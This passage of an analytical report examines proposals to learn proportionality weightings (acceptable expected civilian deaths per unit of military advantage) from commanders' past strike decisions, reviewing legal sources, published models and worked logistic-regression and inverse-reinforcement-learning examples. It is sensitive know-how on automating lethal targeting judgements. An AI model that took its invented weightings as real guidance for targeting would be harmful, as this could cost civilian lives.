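# Learning proportionality weightings from past commanders' targeting decisions

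## What is a proportionality decision, and what could be learned from past ones?

The law of armed conflict accepts that attacks on military targets will sometimes kill civilians, but its proportionality rule forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the anticipated military advantage. The rule gives no scale for comparing the two. Commanders compare them anyway, and their staffs often keep a file of each decision. One proposal is to train a computer system on those files to infer how much civilian harm commanders have in practice accepted for a given military advantage. Software could then apply that weighting to new cases, either to advise an officer or to control a weapon.

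### The rule and its timing

The rule is in Article 51(5)(b) of *Additional Protocol I of 1977*, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The article forbids an attack that "may be expected to cause" civilian deaths, civilian injuries or damage to civilian property, singly or together, if the harm "would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Incidental harm is death, injury or damage that an attack causes to civilians and their property without aiming at them. A separate rule bans deliberate attacks on civilians, so proportionality matters only when the target is lawful.

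Article 57 of the same treaty puts the duty on "those who plan or decide upon an attack" and requires them to cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the harm would be excessive. A pilot who finds far more civilians at the target than the planners expected must therefore reassess whether the attack is proportionate. The International Criminal Court's founding treaty sets a higher bar for individual guilt, requiring that the harm be "clearly excessive". A system that learned only to avoid war crimes would therefore learn a weaker standard than the ordinary rule.

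"Expected" and "anticipated" both refer to what is foreseen before an attack. Gisel, in *The Principle of Proportionality in the Rules Governing the Conduct of Hostilities*, the report of a 2016 meeting of about twenty military and legal experts, stresses that decision-makers must judge on the information reasonably available to them at the time. A strike may therefore have been lawful even if it killed twenty people whose presence nobody could have discovered, and a reckless strike may have been unlawful even if it killed no one. Anyone learning from past decisions should start with the information the commander had and the decision that followed, rather than the number of people killed. A strike record is a file containing the target, the estimates, the legal advice and the decision, together with the reported results if the attack went ahead. The results help show whether the estimates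 were accurate. One expert at the meeting argued that when results keep departing from forecasts, commanders ought to change their forecasts for later attacks in the same conflict.

### Three steps, only one of them a forecast

In *AWS compliance with the ethical principle of proportionality*, the philosopher Maciek Zając (2023) divides a proportionality decision into three steps: estimating the incidental harm, assessing the military advantage, and judging whether the harm is excessive. Different people can carry out different steps.

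The first step is largely a forecast. A collateral damage estimate uses a set method to predict what a particular weapon will do to civilians and their property at a particular place and time, such as whether a 2,000-pound bomb dropped on a bridge will bring down the apartment block beside it. Zając calls this physics rather than ethics, and staffs already use software for it. Indirect harm is harder to forecast, as when a strike cuts a city's electricity and people die because they cannot call an ambulance. Even then, events can in principle prove the forecast wrong.

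Military advantage is harder to measure. It consists mostly of ground gained and enemy forces weakened, but the value of either depends on the plan. Destroying one tank may achieve little, or it may open the road that a whole offensive needs. Gisel's experts likewise said that the advantage of killing an armed group's leader depends on how the death would affect future enemy operations, including how easily someone else could take over. A staff can rank such gains and sometimes count them in vehicles or kilometres, but it can rarely say how many lives an attack will save.

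The commander must then compare the expected civilian harm with the anticipated military advantage, which have no common unit. A committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the prosecutor of the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) wrote in 2000 that the comparison is "often between unlike quantities and values". The committee found extreme cases clear. An attacker may not bomb a refugee camp because the refugees are knitting socks for soldiers, but may bomb an ammunition dump even if a farmer is ploughing nearby. Most real cases fall between these extremes.

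A common unit would not settle them either. Zając imagines an attack that will certainly kill three enemy soldiers and two civilians, with no further tactical gain. Although both the gain and the harm are now counted in lives, he still says the answer depends partly on what ratio is usual in that kind of fighting. Different kinds of civilian harm are also hard to weigh against each other. Gisel's experts agreed that civilian lives count for more than civilian property and a school for more than a shop, but they disagreed on whether destruction of property could ever be grave enough to outweigh a single life.

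### Whose judgement counts

Because the comparison has no unit, its result depends on whose values are used. The ICTY committee observed that a human rights lawyer and an experienced combat commander would probably assign different relative values to military advantage and civilian injury, and it proposed using those of the "reasonable military commander". This standard is now usually understood to mean what a competent commander could have concluded before the attack from the information reasonably available. The tribunal's judges applied a similar test in the case of Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general. They considered whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's circumstances, making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected excessive civilian casualties.

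The word "could" allows for more than one acceptable answer. Several of Gisel's experts thought that two commanders might value the same strike differently without either being unreasonable, so long as they share a sense of the outer limit. This is a difficulty for the whole proposal, because the legal standard marks the edge of a range of acceptable answers, while a learned rate of exchange would be one point, or at best a narrow band, on the scale. Experts also disagree about where the edge lies.

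"The commander's decision" also draws on the work of several people. Analysts or software supply the damage estimate, intelligence staff describe the target, and a legal adviser gives an opinion. When troops under fire call for artillery support, the staff of an operations centre check the direction of fire, the nearby population and the list of protected sites. The head of the centre usually decides, on the advice of an artillery specialist, the legal adviser and anyone else available. A patrol caught in an ambush can typically do none of this, and Gisel's experts considered the full assessment mainly a matter for planned operations.

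Rank also affects what goes into the record. Senior officers see how a target fits into the campaign, whereas Zając notes that small units often do not know what a target is worth to the larger plan. Procedures also differ between forces. According to Gisel's experts, American staffs assess proportionality at the end, after taking every feasible precaution to reduce the harm, while some European forces assess it early and then repeat the assessment. Records of two similar strikes may therefore describe them at different stages of planning.

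### What a weighting is, and where one could come from

A weighting is the rate at which a decision rule trades expected incidental harm against military advantage. Suppose a staff scores the advantage of every proposed strike from 0 to 10. A commander approves a strike scored 6 when the forecast is three civilian deaths, but refuses it at four. She approves a strike scored 2 at one death and refuses it at two. Her choices fit a weighting of one expected death for every two points of advantage, though she may never have thought of it that way and the law does not use such points. A realistic version would need further weights for injuries, homes and power supplies. It would also need some way of handling uncertainty, since a strike may offer a small but nearly certain gain while carrying a low risk of killing many civilians.

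People can set a weighting in advance. Zając discusses a "price tag" approach, in which commanders decide beforehand how much incidental harm they would accept to destroy a given type of military hardware. A senior officer could likewise set a limit for a single important target before the mission starts. Many armed forces already use a number that looks similar, the non-combatant casualty value. If the forecast of civilian deaths exceeds it, the strike needs approval from a higher level of command. Gisel's experts reported that in recent conflicts this number had fallen from double digits to single digits, and sometimes to zero. However, the number only determines who must approve a strike. A strike above it may still go ahead, and it does not specify how much military advantage would justify the expected deaths.

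Experts can also write the rule down. The legal scholar J. D. Wright proposed a grid that grades both harm and advantage as marginal, moderate or substantial. Substantial harm for marginal advantage is excessive. Where the grades match, Wright would treat the attack as proportionate but advise against it in a counter-insurgency. Some of Gisel's experts confirmed that armed forces have used such grids for years, and that some grids use numbers instead of words. Zając objects that a grid only moves the vagueness, because staffs must then argue about what "moderate" means.

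The remaining possibility, which the rest of this report examines, is to infer the weighting from decisions that commanders have already made. This is appealing because people often decide cases with some confidence but struggle to state the principle they used, a point Zając makes about proportionality. If the principle is present in the choices, a system might extract it without anyone having to state it. Machine learning offers two main ways to try this.

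### Copying choices and inferring aims

Imitation learning trains a system to choose as recorded decision-makers chose. In its most direct form, often called behaviour cloning, each training example pairs a situation with what the expert did in it. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, describe the result as a general mapping from situations to actions that can also handle new situations if they resemble the old ones. With strike records, the situation would be the contents of the file and the action would be approval or refusal. Given a new file, the system would predict what the commanders would have done. It would not in general do better than they did, and Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis warn that a poor expert's errors pass into the copy. The training data also normally include only the choice, so an approval after an hour of doubt looks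 the same as one that nobody questioned. And the system contains no weighting that anyone can read off. Finding out that it behaves as though one death were worth two points, for example, requires changing the inputs and watching the predictions.

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer the objective behind observed choices. In ordinary reinforcement learning, programmers write a reward function, a formula that scores outcomes, and the system learns by trial which actions earn a high score. The inverse problem, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), is to start from behaviour and find a reward function that would make it the best choice. Driving is the standard example. A good driver balances several aims at once, and Abbeel and Ng point out in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004) that it can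 be hard to write down exactly how those aims should trade off. They assume that the expert is maximising a weighted sum of known features, and they use the expert's behaviour to look for the weights. For strikes, the features would include expected deaths, damage and anticipated advantage.

An imitator of the invented commander above would answer her next file with "approve" or "refuse". Inverse reinforcement learning would return something like "one death for two points", which other people could read, dispute, and apply to targets she never considered. That is closer to what the proposal promises, but it requires stronger assumptions. According to *A Survey of Imitation Learning* (2023), the usual approach assumes that the expert acts optimally, which is a lot to assume of officers deciding in wartime. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) adds that several reward functions may lead to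 the same behaviour. Abbeel and Ng accept that their algorithm may never recover the expert's true reward function, even though the resulting behaviour scores nearly as well as the expert's under that function. This hardly matters for a machine that only has to drive well, but it matters a lot when the aim is to learn the weights themselves.

### A system that recommends and a weapon that acts

Either method could be used in a decision-support system or an autonomous weapon. A decision-support system gives information or recommendations to the people who make the decision. Under the US Department of Defense definition that Zając adopts, an autonomous weapon selects and engages targets without further human intervention once someone has activated it.

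*Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations* (2025) simulates the advisory kind, with a human operator and an AI decision-support agent working through a proportionality assessment together in a mission-planning cell. They reach a lawful balance at first, but it is fragile when uncertainty about the surroundings is high. The operator is represented by numbers for expertise, trust and workload, so the result is little evidence of how real staffs would behave, but it is a reason to test them. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025) also treats a system's output as something to weigh against the current situation, usually under human control.

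If the software only makes a recommendation, an officer can still reject a bad weighting. That officer may know things that are missing from the file and carries the duty under Article 57. A weapon would apply the same weighting to whatever it met after launch. Zając's scheme for targeted strikes avoids this by having a commander judge the advantage and set the acceptable harm beforehand, so that the weapon only forecasts the harm and compares it with the limit. He thinks that no software short of human-level intelligence can judge excessiveness, and a weapon with a learned weighting would take over this step, which he reserves for people. The difference between a recommendation and a weapon that decides is smaller when time is short. Gisel's experts noted that decisions on targets that appear without warning are made in less time and with less intelligence. An officer making such a decision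 has little chance to do more with a recommendation than accept or refuse it.

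## Who has proposed learning from past decisions, and what has been built?

The clearest proposal to train software on past wartime decisions comes from Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia. Researchers have published several computer models of proportionality, but the best documented ones learn from a rule that experts wrote, or would learn from scores that annotators give to imagined attacks.

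### Deeks's proposal

Deeks (2020), in *Coding the Law of Armed Conflict*, proposed a three-step process for building algorithms that are sensitive to the law of armed conflict. She restated it in a 2022 summary of the same title for the Lieber Institute, a research centre at the US Military Academy. She agrees with sceptics that abstract legal concepts that depend on context are very hard to translate directly into code, and that successes, such as tax-return software, are few. She sees more promise in the approach used in criminal courts, where software predicts how dangerous a person is and a judge then decides on bail, parole or sentence. Programmers take account of the law when they choose what to predict, and a person applies the law after seeing the prediction.

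In the first phase, lawyers and coders identify the relevant rules and choose the features, which are the facts about a case that the software takes as input. Deeks uses the example of detention, where the features for predicting whether someone is an imperative threat to security might include hostile acts, age, past detentions, ties to armed groups, former jobs, tribal relationships and communications networks. In the second phase, programmers work with lawyers and military operators to train the software on past cases that contain those features. In the third, the software makes a prediction about a person or object, with a level of confidence. Military lawyers then assess whether the person or object meets the legal test and advise the commander.

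Deeks also lists whether a particular attack would be proportional among the predictions that armed forces may want. The detention example does not carry over easily to this one. A man's later conduct could confirm or refute a prediction that he is a security threat, even if detaining him makes that hard to observe, but no later event can show that an attack was proportional. Software trained on strike records would instead predict what the people in those records decided.

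The lawyer's role also changes. In the detention case, the software estimates how threatening the man is, and the lawyer decides whether that is threatening enough. If the software outputs "proportional", that is already the legal conclusion, and the lawyer can agree or disagree but has no further test to apply. Deeks's scheme would fit proportionality better if the software estimated only the inputs to the judgment, such as how many people are likely to be in a building at three in the morning, or how long similar strikes kept a bridge closed. The lawyer and the commander would then make the comparison themselves, but the system would not learn a weighting.

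Deeks suggests programming the system narrowly and showing only high-confidence recommendations. This is sensible caution for detention. In proportionality decisions, though, high confidence would mean that commanders had mostly agreed about similar files, as they presumably would in extreme cases. The system would show no recommendation in the disputed cases between the extremes. That may be right, but staffs need advice more on those cases than on the easy ones.

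She expects the software to make targeting and detention decisions faster and more accurate. She also thinks building it would be useful in itself. Officials would have to agree on which bodies of law apply and which factors count, and people from outside the Defense Department could take part because much of this work could happen before deployment. Putting numbers on features and confidence levels might push officers to state more clearly what drives the decisions they make without a computer. Armed forces could get most of these benefits without training a model, since a staff would learn much the same by debating which factors to list until it agreed.

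Auditing, however, does need the data. Deeks thinks these algorithms may make it easier for armed forces to recreate and audit their own decisions. For proportionality, an inspector could run a trained model over a year of files and pull out the approvals that it would have predicted as refusals. If there were thirty, and twenty-five came from one headquarters, the inspector would know where to start reading. That pattern would not prove that anyone broke the law, since an unusual decision may be the right one. Auditing is a much easier task for a model than giving advice before a strike, because the model only has to find decisions that are out of line with the rest, whether or not the rest were right.

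Deeks expects the work to be difficult because it requires a lot of high-quality data, which may not exist for strikes, as well as protection against hacking, frequent retesting, and trial and error in choosing the features. She would keep lawyers at the beginning and end of the process, at least until war becomes "hyperwar", meaning fighting too fast for people to follow.

### Models that recover a written rule

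Clara Maathuis, a researcher at the Open University of the Netherlands, has built several small models that classify attacks as proportional or disproportional. *Q-Learning Model for Proportionality Assessment in Military Operations* (Maathuis, 2026) uses Q-learning, a standard form of reinforcement learning. The program keeps a table with a score for each action in each situation, and adjusts the scores after every reward.

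Her situations combine civilian injuries, civilian deaths and military advantage, each rated low, medium or high, with damage to civilian objects, rated yes or no. That makes 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 54 situations. At each training step the program draws one at random and labels it "proportional" or "disproportional". It receives +10 if the label matches an expert rule and −10 if it does not. Nine times in ten it chooses the label with the higher score so far, and otherwise it picks at random so that it keeps trying both.

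After each answer, the score for that answer moves a tenth of the way towards

r + 0.9 × (the best score available in the next situation),

where r is the reward just received. The second term stands for future rewards. In most uses of reinforcement learning it does the important work, because a move in chess changes the position that comes next. Here the next situation is another random draw, whatever the program answered. The term therefore adds the same amount on average to both answers, and the one that earned +10 comes out ahead. Training amounts to filling in an answer sheet with 54 rows by trial and error, while the expert rule marks each attempt.

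Maathuis reports 100% accuracy, with 34 situations correctly classed as proportional and 20 as disproportional. These are the same 54 situations the program trained on. She held none back for testing, and there were no new ones to test because the table contains every case that can arise. The result shows, unsurprisingly, that the method can recover a rule someone has already written down.

In a second version, Maathuis counts psychological harm as part of civilian injury. The program again matches the rule perfectly, but now 32 situations are proportional and 22 disproportional. Counting psychological harm changed the classification of a net two situations. For a lawyer this is the more interesting result, although the rule alone determined it before the program ran. Maathuis bases her data on a formal vocabulary for cyber operations that she developed earlier with two colleagues, and she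 uses no commanders' decisions at any stage.

Inverse reinforcement learning would work in the opposite direction, inferring the scoring from commanders' answers. Maathuis's categories are also vague, like those in Wright's grid. A staff would have to decide whether four expected deaths are "low" or "medium" before it could look anything up, and much of the disagreement would probably be about that decision.

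In *Proportionality Assessment in Military Operations Based on SARSA and PPO Models* (2026), Maathuis tries two other algorithms on the same 54 situations. SARSA resembles Q-learning, but it updates each score using the answer the program gives next, even if it picked that answer at random. PPO, or proximal policy optimisation, adjusts the probability of each answer directly and limits the size of each change. PPO matches the rule in every situation, while SARSA matches it in about 44% of them, or 41% when psychological harm counts.

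Maathuis attributes SARSA's errors to limited exploration and to the way its estimates build on one another. But its 44% accuracy is worse than random guessing and does not fit the rewards she reports. With +10 for a right answer and −10 for a wrong one, a program that is wrong more often than right on evenly drawn situations should lose points overall, yet SARSA settled at about +48 per episode, close to PPO's +52. Something in the training or the scoring probably went wrong, so the comparison is weak evidence about which algorithm suits proportionality. Maathuis raises possible overfitting, where a model fits its training cases but fails on others, and recommends adding variables and data.

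Maathuis and Scharringa (2025), in *Hybrid AI Model for Proportionality Assessment in Military Operations*, combine a neural network with fuzzy logic, which lets a case belong partly to several categories. For example, expected deaths might be 0.7 "medium" and 0.3 "high". The model's rules are written in ordinary words. One classes an attack as highly disproportional if injuries are low, deaths are high, civilian objects are damaged and the military advantage is very low. Each rule applies to the degree that its conditions are met, and the model combines the results of all the rules into a final answer. Training adjusts the category boundaries and each rule's contribution to reduce the error. Readable rules are an advantage because an officer could object to one without rejecting the whole system.

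The work builds on *Tackling Uncertainty Through Probabilistic Modelling of Proportionality in Military Operations* (Maathuis and Chockalingam, 2023), which uses separate probabilistic models for collateral damage and military advantage. Maathuis and Scharringa tested four versions. Two choose between "proportional" and "disproportional", and two divide "disproportional" into three grades. The table gives the accuracy of all these models.

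| Model | Without psychological harm | With psychological harm |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 100% | 100% |
| SARSA | about 44% | about 41% |
| PPO | 100% | 100% |
| Neuro-fuzzy, two answers | 72% | 64% |
| Neuro-fuzzy, four answers | 61% | 68% |

The neuro-fuzzy figures are hard to interpret because Maathuis and Scharringa do not describe any set of real or invented strikes behind them, or report how many of the cases were proportional. If 70% were, a program that always answered "proportional" would score 70%.

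In the right-hand column, the version with four answers surprisingly scores higher than the version with two. Merging the three grades of "disproportional" would turn four answers into two, and that can never lower the score. Maathuis and Scharringa conclude that the process is better modelled either from a simple angle or from an advanced one. If both versions were given the same cases, a likelier explanation is that the two-answer version trained badly or that the results are noisy.

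### A formula with the weight left open

A group of lawyers and computer scientists in Amsterdam and The Hague has written the proportionality comparison as a formula. Kwik, Zurek and van Engers (2022), in *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices*, treat an attack as passing the test if

IH / MA ≤ p,

where IH is the expected incidental harm, MA is the anticipated military advantage, and p is the threshold beyond which harm is excessive. For the invented commander who accepted one expected death for every two points of advantage, p would be 0.5. So p is a weighting, and the authors leave it as a symbol. Like the legal standard, it is an outer limit, below which several different attacks may all be acceptable.

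The formula needs numbers for harm and advantage, and *Model of a military autonomous device following International Humanitarian Law* (Zurek, Kwik and van Engers, 2023) describes how to get them. Software lists the possible results of an attack and estimates the probability of each. It then multiplies each probability by a score for how far that result serves a given aim, such as military advantage, and adds up the products. An attack with an 80% chance of destroying a depot worth 5 points and a 20% chance of having no effect has an expected advantage of 4.

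The 2023 version also restates the threshold in terms of civilian well-being, which falls as harm rises. As printed, it permits an attack if the advantage is *at most* p times civilian well-being, so an attack could fail for offering too much advantage. This is almost certainly a mistake, since the comparison is correct in the 2022 version. A commander would spot it as soon as someone tried the formula on two or three examples, and any learned weighting would be worth testing the same way.

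The group's first step in this direction was a weighting model for decision-support systems, published in Zurek, Woodcock and colleagues' *Computational Modelling of the Proportionality Analysis under International Humanitarian Law* (2022). As Zurek, Kwik and van Engers describe it, the model calculates broad values such as military advantage from narrower ones, including ground gained and disruption of enemy activity. For this kind of calculation, someone has to decide how much weight to give a kilometre of ground relative to a disrupted supply line, and then how much civilian harm the total military advantage can justify.

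Zurek, Kwik and van Engers propose two sources for the scores. An expert can write a formula based on the type of weapon and the numbers of soldiers, civilians and buildings. Alternatively, human annotators can score a set of possible results, and a machine-learning program can learn to predict the scores of new ones. The annotators need not be commanders. The authors suggest an existing method for online democratic deliberation as a possible model for collecting the scores, but members of the public might well value civilian life and military gain differently from the reasonable military commander.

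Experts are another possible source. *Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine* (2024) reports an experiment that gathered judgements about antiterrorist military practice from 331 lawyers and legal academics. But someone scoring an imagined attack loses nothing by rating civilian life very highly, whereas a commander who refuses a real strike may have to explain the refusal to the unit that asked for it. This is one reason to want real decisions, despite their faults.

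The 2023 article contains only a suggestion about p itself, though it comes closer to learning from commanders than anything else in these models. Zurek, Kwik and van Engers assume that all commanders would prefer five civilian deaths to ten. It is less clear whether a farmer's death is less grave than a health worker's, or whether destroying a museum full of art is worse than destroying a hotel with civilians inside. If the enemy's high command were meeting in one of these buildings, reasonable commanders might disagree about attacking it, and they probably couldn't state the weight they gave to each extra officer killed or waiter injured. The three researchers suggest that a fuller framework of relevant factors could help people discover the weights "inductively" from many cases. They do not specify which cases, or how the induction would work.

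Their design keeps the legal tests explicit, so a reviewer can see which one an attack failed, but it allows less transparent methods, such as neural networks, to supply the scores. A reviewer might therefore see that an attack passed because its ratio was 0.4 and the limit was 0.5, but not be able to find out why the network scored the harm so low. The authors accept that the scoring is the hard and controversial part.

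Neither this framework nor Maathuis's reinforcement-learning models learned from real records of approved and refused strikes. Kwik and colleagues think militaries may be developing comparable systems, and expect any such work to remain confidential. The published models are therefore a poor guide to what armed forces have tried, and outsiders could not check the results of a confidential system.

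### Is statistical output fit to recommend an answer?

Taylor Woodcock, who co-authored the 2022 weighting model, has since argued that machine-learning systems are unfit to recommend conclusions about proportionality. She distinguishes them from systems that supply information, such as a forecast of where civilians will be, but she worries about those too, because unreliable, biased or opaque output may shape what a commander thinks about. She objects more fundamentally to recommendations because of the kind of judgement the law requires.

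Woodcock argues that this judgement depends on the circumstances of the particular attack. A model assesses a new case by how well it fits the correlations in its training data, so it never considers those circumstances on their own merits. Suppose some of the people near a target have been carrying ammunition to fighters on the front line. Civilians who take a direct part in hostilities lose their protection while they do so, and harm to them does not count as incidental harm. A human adviser can work out that this matters even if it has never come up before, but a model can use the fact only if the file contains it. The model may also rely on an irrelevant detail that happened to accompany past approvals, such as which headquarters sent the request. Woodcock does not think more data would solve this, because commanders also draw on the background of the conflict and of their own institution.

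The argument is strongest for new kinds of case. But lawyers and commanders also reason from earlier cases, and much of the context could go into a file. Armed forces could measure how much the missing context matters by giving some experienced officers only the file and others the full briefing, then counting how often the two groups reach different answers.

Woodcock also argues that the comparison is qualitative, that counting casualties will not supply the missing common measure, and that "reasonable" gets its meaning from commanders' training, experience and shared practice. But a model that copies decisions does not need a common measure. It only has to predict "approve" or "refuse", and its predictions can be accurate even if it understands nothing. If reasonableness comes from shared practice, records of that practice should contain some information about it. Woodcock is still right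 that predicting a decision is different from making one.

The rest of her case concerns the value of life. She argues that people can appreciate what a death means because they are sentient and mortal, and software is neither. She draws support from the Martens Clause, which has appeared in treaties on war since 1899 and keeps people under the protection of "the principles of humanity" where no treaty covers the situation. She also rejects the defence that software need only comply with the law better than people do. The law aims to limit harm partly by requiring a certain quality of decision-making, which good results alone would not supply. These arguments are strong against a weapon that decides by itself, but weaker where an officer decides, because the officer can value life whatever is on the screen.

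Deeks offers an answer of this sort, since in her scheme military lawyers still apply the law and the commander still decides. She and Woodcock barely disagree about most of her proposal. A prediction that a man belongs to an armed group is information in Woodcock's sense, which Woodcock would treat with caution but does not rule out. They disagree about software that predicts whether an attack is proportional.

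Whether the lawyer's presence is enough depends on how she uses the recommendation. If she works through the file before looking at the software's answer, she exercises her own judgement and gains a second opinion. But if she sees "proportional, 94%" first and then looks for reasons to disagree, her assessment starts from the software's answer. The figure is also easy to misread as the probability that the attack is lawful, when it is the model's confidence that past commanders would have approved. Woodcock expects reliance on such a system to change the nature of the assessment. Deeks offers no evidence that it would not, and she concedes, in her exception for hyperwar, that lawyers may one day be too slow.

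An experiment could help settle this. Researchers could give legal advisers the same invented files, some with no recommendation, some with a sound one, and some with one that a panel of senior lawyers considers plainly wrong. They would vary the time allowed and count how often the advisers accepted the wrong recommendations. If advisers with two hours caught nearly all of them and advisers with five minutes caught few, Deeks's safeguard would work for planned strikes but not for hurried ones.

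The software could also retrieve the ten most similar past files and show each commander's decision and the legal advice that went with it, without giving a verdict of its own. An adviser could then explain why the present case differs, much as lawyers already do with precedents. This would partly address Woodcock's concern about context and keep Deeks's lawyer involved, but the people reading the files would still do the weighting in their heads.

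## How would weights be computed from recorded decisions?

An analyst would turn each strike record into a short row of numbers, note whether the commander approved the strike, and fit a formula that predicts the approvals from the numbers. The weighting is a ratio of two coefficients in the formula. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) describes a close civilian parallel, in which health economists study which treatments physicians choose and try to quantify how the physicians trade off risk against benefit.

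### From a file to a row of numbers

The row needs at least two entries, the expected civilian deaths (H) and the anticipated military advantage (A). H comes from the collateral damage estimate the commander had at the time. Five nearly certain deaths and a one-in-ten chance of fifty deaths both give H = 5, so an analyst who thinks commanders treat them differently has to add a column for risk.

A is harder, because the file probably describes the target in words, such as "brigade command post, high priority", and somebody has to decide whether that is a 3 or a 7. *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation* makes the general point that using AI in targeting requires people to convert qualitative judgements into quantitative ones. Here they have to do this before the program starts learning, and its result can only be in the scorer's units.

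Who scores a strike's advantage (A), and when, can make a large difference to the weights. Officers who want a strike approved have a reason to score its advantage high. Someone who scores the file afterwards, knowing that the commander said yes, may choose a score that makes the decision look sensible. The formula would then predict approvals very well from A, but only because the approvals had influenced A. A fresh panel that doesn't know the outcomes avoids both problems, but its score may differ from the value the commander had in mind. A simple check is to have two panels score the same 200 files on the same written scale, then fit the formula separately to each panel's scores. If one fit gives three deaths per step of advantage and the other gives five, much of the "commanders' weighting" comes from the panels.

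The analyst then records each decision as 1 for approval or 0 for refusal. Some decisions don't fit this coding well. Suppose a commander is offered a strike with eight expected deaths, asks for a smaller bomb, and approves the new plan with two expected deaths. Recording a refusal at eight and an approval at two could be misleading, because she might have accepted eight if no smaller bomb had been available. The files also leave out strikes that nobody proposed, which distorts the fit.

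### The simplest model

Logistic regression is the standard way to predict a yes-or-no answer from numbers. The analyst first combines the entries into a single score,

R = b + wA·A − wH·H,

and then converts it into a probability with the logistic function:

P(approval) = 1 / (1 + e^(−R)).

When R is zero, the probability is 50%. It approaches 100% as R rises and 0% as R falls. The weights wA and wH determine how strongly advantage and expected deaths affect the answer, and b represents the commanders' general readiness to approve.

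Take an invented example with b = −1, wA = 1.2 and wH = 0.4. The formula then gives these approval probabilities:

| Expected civilian deaths | Advantage scored 3 | Advantage scored 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 97% |
| 5 | 65% | 86% |
| 6.5 | 50% | 77% |
| 9.5 | 23% | 50% |
| 12 | 10% | 27% |

With R set to zero, the odds are even at A = 3 when 0.4·H = −1 + 3.6, so H = 6.5. At A = 4, they are even when 0.4·H = −1 + 4.8, so H = 9.5. One more step of advantage therefore offsets three more expected deaths, a trade-off equal to wA/wH.

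This is a marginal rate, which is easy to confuse with the total harm per unit of advantage. At A = 3, the commanders reach even odds at 6.5 expected deaths, or about 2.2 per point. The Amsterdam and Hague group's formula caps harm divided by advantage at p, so its limit is a line through zero, whereas the line in this example starts lower because b is negative. Someone who used three deaths per point as p would permit nine expected deaths at A = 3, but the commanders in the example would approve such a strike only about 27% of the time.

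The size of the weights matters as well as their ratio. If all three numbers doubled, the even-odds points would stay at 6.5 and 9.5, but the answers would become more predictable from the inputs. At A = 3, approval would fall from 90% to 10% over about five and a half extra deaths instead of eleven. Small weights mean that commanders often gave different answers to files with the same numbers.

A straight-line formula can also give nonsensical answers outside the range of the data. In the example, it gives a strike with no advantage and no expected deaths a 27% chance of approval, although there would be no reason to carry it out. If no file has more than fifteen expected deaths, the formula still produces a probability for a strike with forty, but only by extending the line past the recorded cases.

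### Fitting the formula

The analyst has the files and must find the weights, usually by maximum likelihood, which chooses the weights that make the recorded decisions as probable as possible. With the invented weights, an approval at A = 3 and H = 5 has a probability of 65%, and a refusal at A = 3 and H = 12 has a probability of 90%. The computer multiplies the probabilities for all the files, then repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly and recalculates the product until it stops rising.

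The weights fit best when the predicted and recorded approvals match in number, total expected deaths and total advantage. Suppose the strikes that commanders approved had 400 expected deaths in total, while the current weights predict approvals with 460. The weight on expected deaths, wH, is then too low, so the computer raises it. It stops adjusting the weights when all three totals match.

This method works only if commanders are somewhat inconsistent. If a line separated every approval from every refusal, as with the commander in the earlier example who always approved at three deaths and always refused at four, the computer could keep improving the fit by making the weights larger without limit, so they would never settle. The decisions would still show roughly where her line lay.

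Weights that fit the recorded decisions well may still misrepresent what commanders valued. Files with many expected deaths may come mostly from crowded cities, where intelligence is also poor. If commanders refused those strikes because of the intelligence, and the data has no column for it, wH will include its effect and the commanders will appear to value civilian life more than they did. Asser Institute's *The influence of AI decision support systems on legal assessments*, which summarises Woodcock's argument, warns that people sometimes mistake such correlations for causes. Adding a column for intelligence quality would fix this case, but only if the files recorded it and someone thought to include it.

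Differences in scoring cause a similar error. Suppose one headquarters scores every target one point too high, so the targets it marks 4 would be marked 3 elsewhere. On targets marked 4, its commander is as likely to approve a strike as to reject it at 6.5 expected civilian deaths, while commanders elsewhere reach that point at 9.5. She appears stricter by three deaths, although she would have made the same decisions as they did on the same targets.

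### Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning

So far this is ordinary statistics. The best-known version of inverse reinforcement learning derives the same formula in a different way. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008), Ziebart, Maas and colleagues wanted to learn what taxi drivers care about from the routes they take. They described each route by 22 quantities, such as the miles driven on each type of road and the number of turns of each type, and assumed that a driver's reward was a weighted sum of those quantities.

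Drivers don't always take the best route, so Ziebart and colleagues needed a rule that gives every route some probability. They required the predicted routes to have the same average counts as the real ones. Many different sets of probabilities satisfy that condition, and they chose the one with the highest entropy, which means that the probabilities are as evenly spread as the condition allows. The idea is to avoid adding preferences that the data do not require. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) calls the resulting distribution "least wrong". It has a simple form when the driver controls exactly where the car goes:

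P(route) = e^(reward of the route) / (the sum of e^(reward) over all possible routes).

Routes with equal rewards are equally likely, and a route's probability rises exponentially with its reward. As with the strike files, the best weights are the ones that make the predicted totals match the recorded totals.

Ziebart and colleagues had GPS data from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles. They trained the model on a fifth of the usable trips and tested it on the other 7,403. Given the start and end of a trip, the model's most likely route shared 79% of its distance with the real one on average, against 72% for a model that chose the fastest route. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe this as predicting nearly 80% of the paths correctly. That overstates the result, because the model matched at least 90% of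 the distance on only 53% of the trips. It still beat every alternative the researchers tried.

They could also express the learned weights in seconds, so that a turn or a mile of local road was equivalent to a certain amount of driving time. This is the same kind of result as "three deaths per step of advantage". But unlike a second, which is the same for every driver, a step of advantage depends on who did the scoring.

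A strike file replaces the thousands of possible routes with two options. Let approval have the reward R = b + wA·A − wH·H, and let refusal have a reward of zero. The route formula then gives

P(approval) = e^R / (e^R + e^0) = 1 / (1 + e^(−R)),

which is the logistic model again. The entropy principle gives the same answer directly. Let q be the probability of approval, and choose q to make

q·R − q·ln q − (1 − q)·ln(1 − q)

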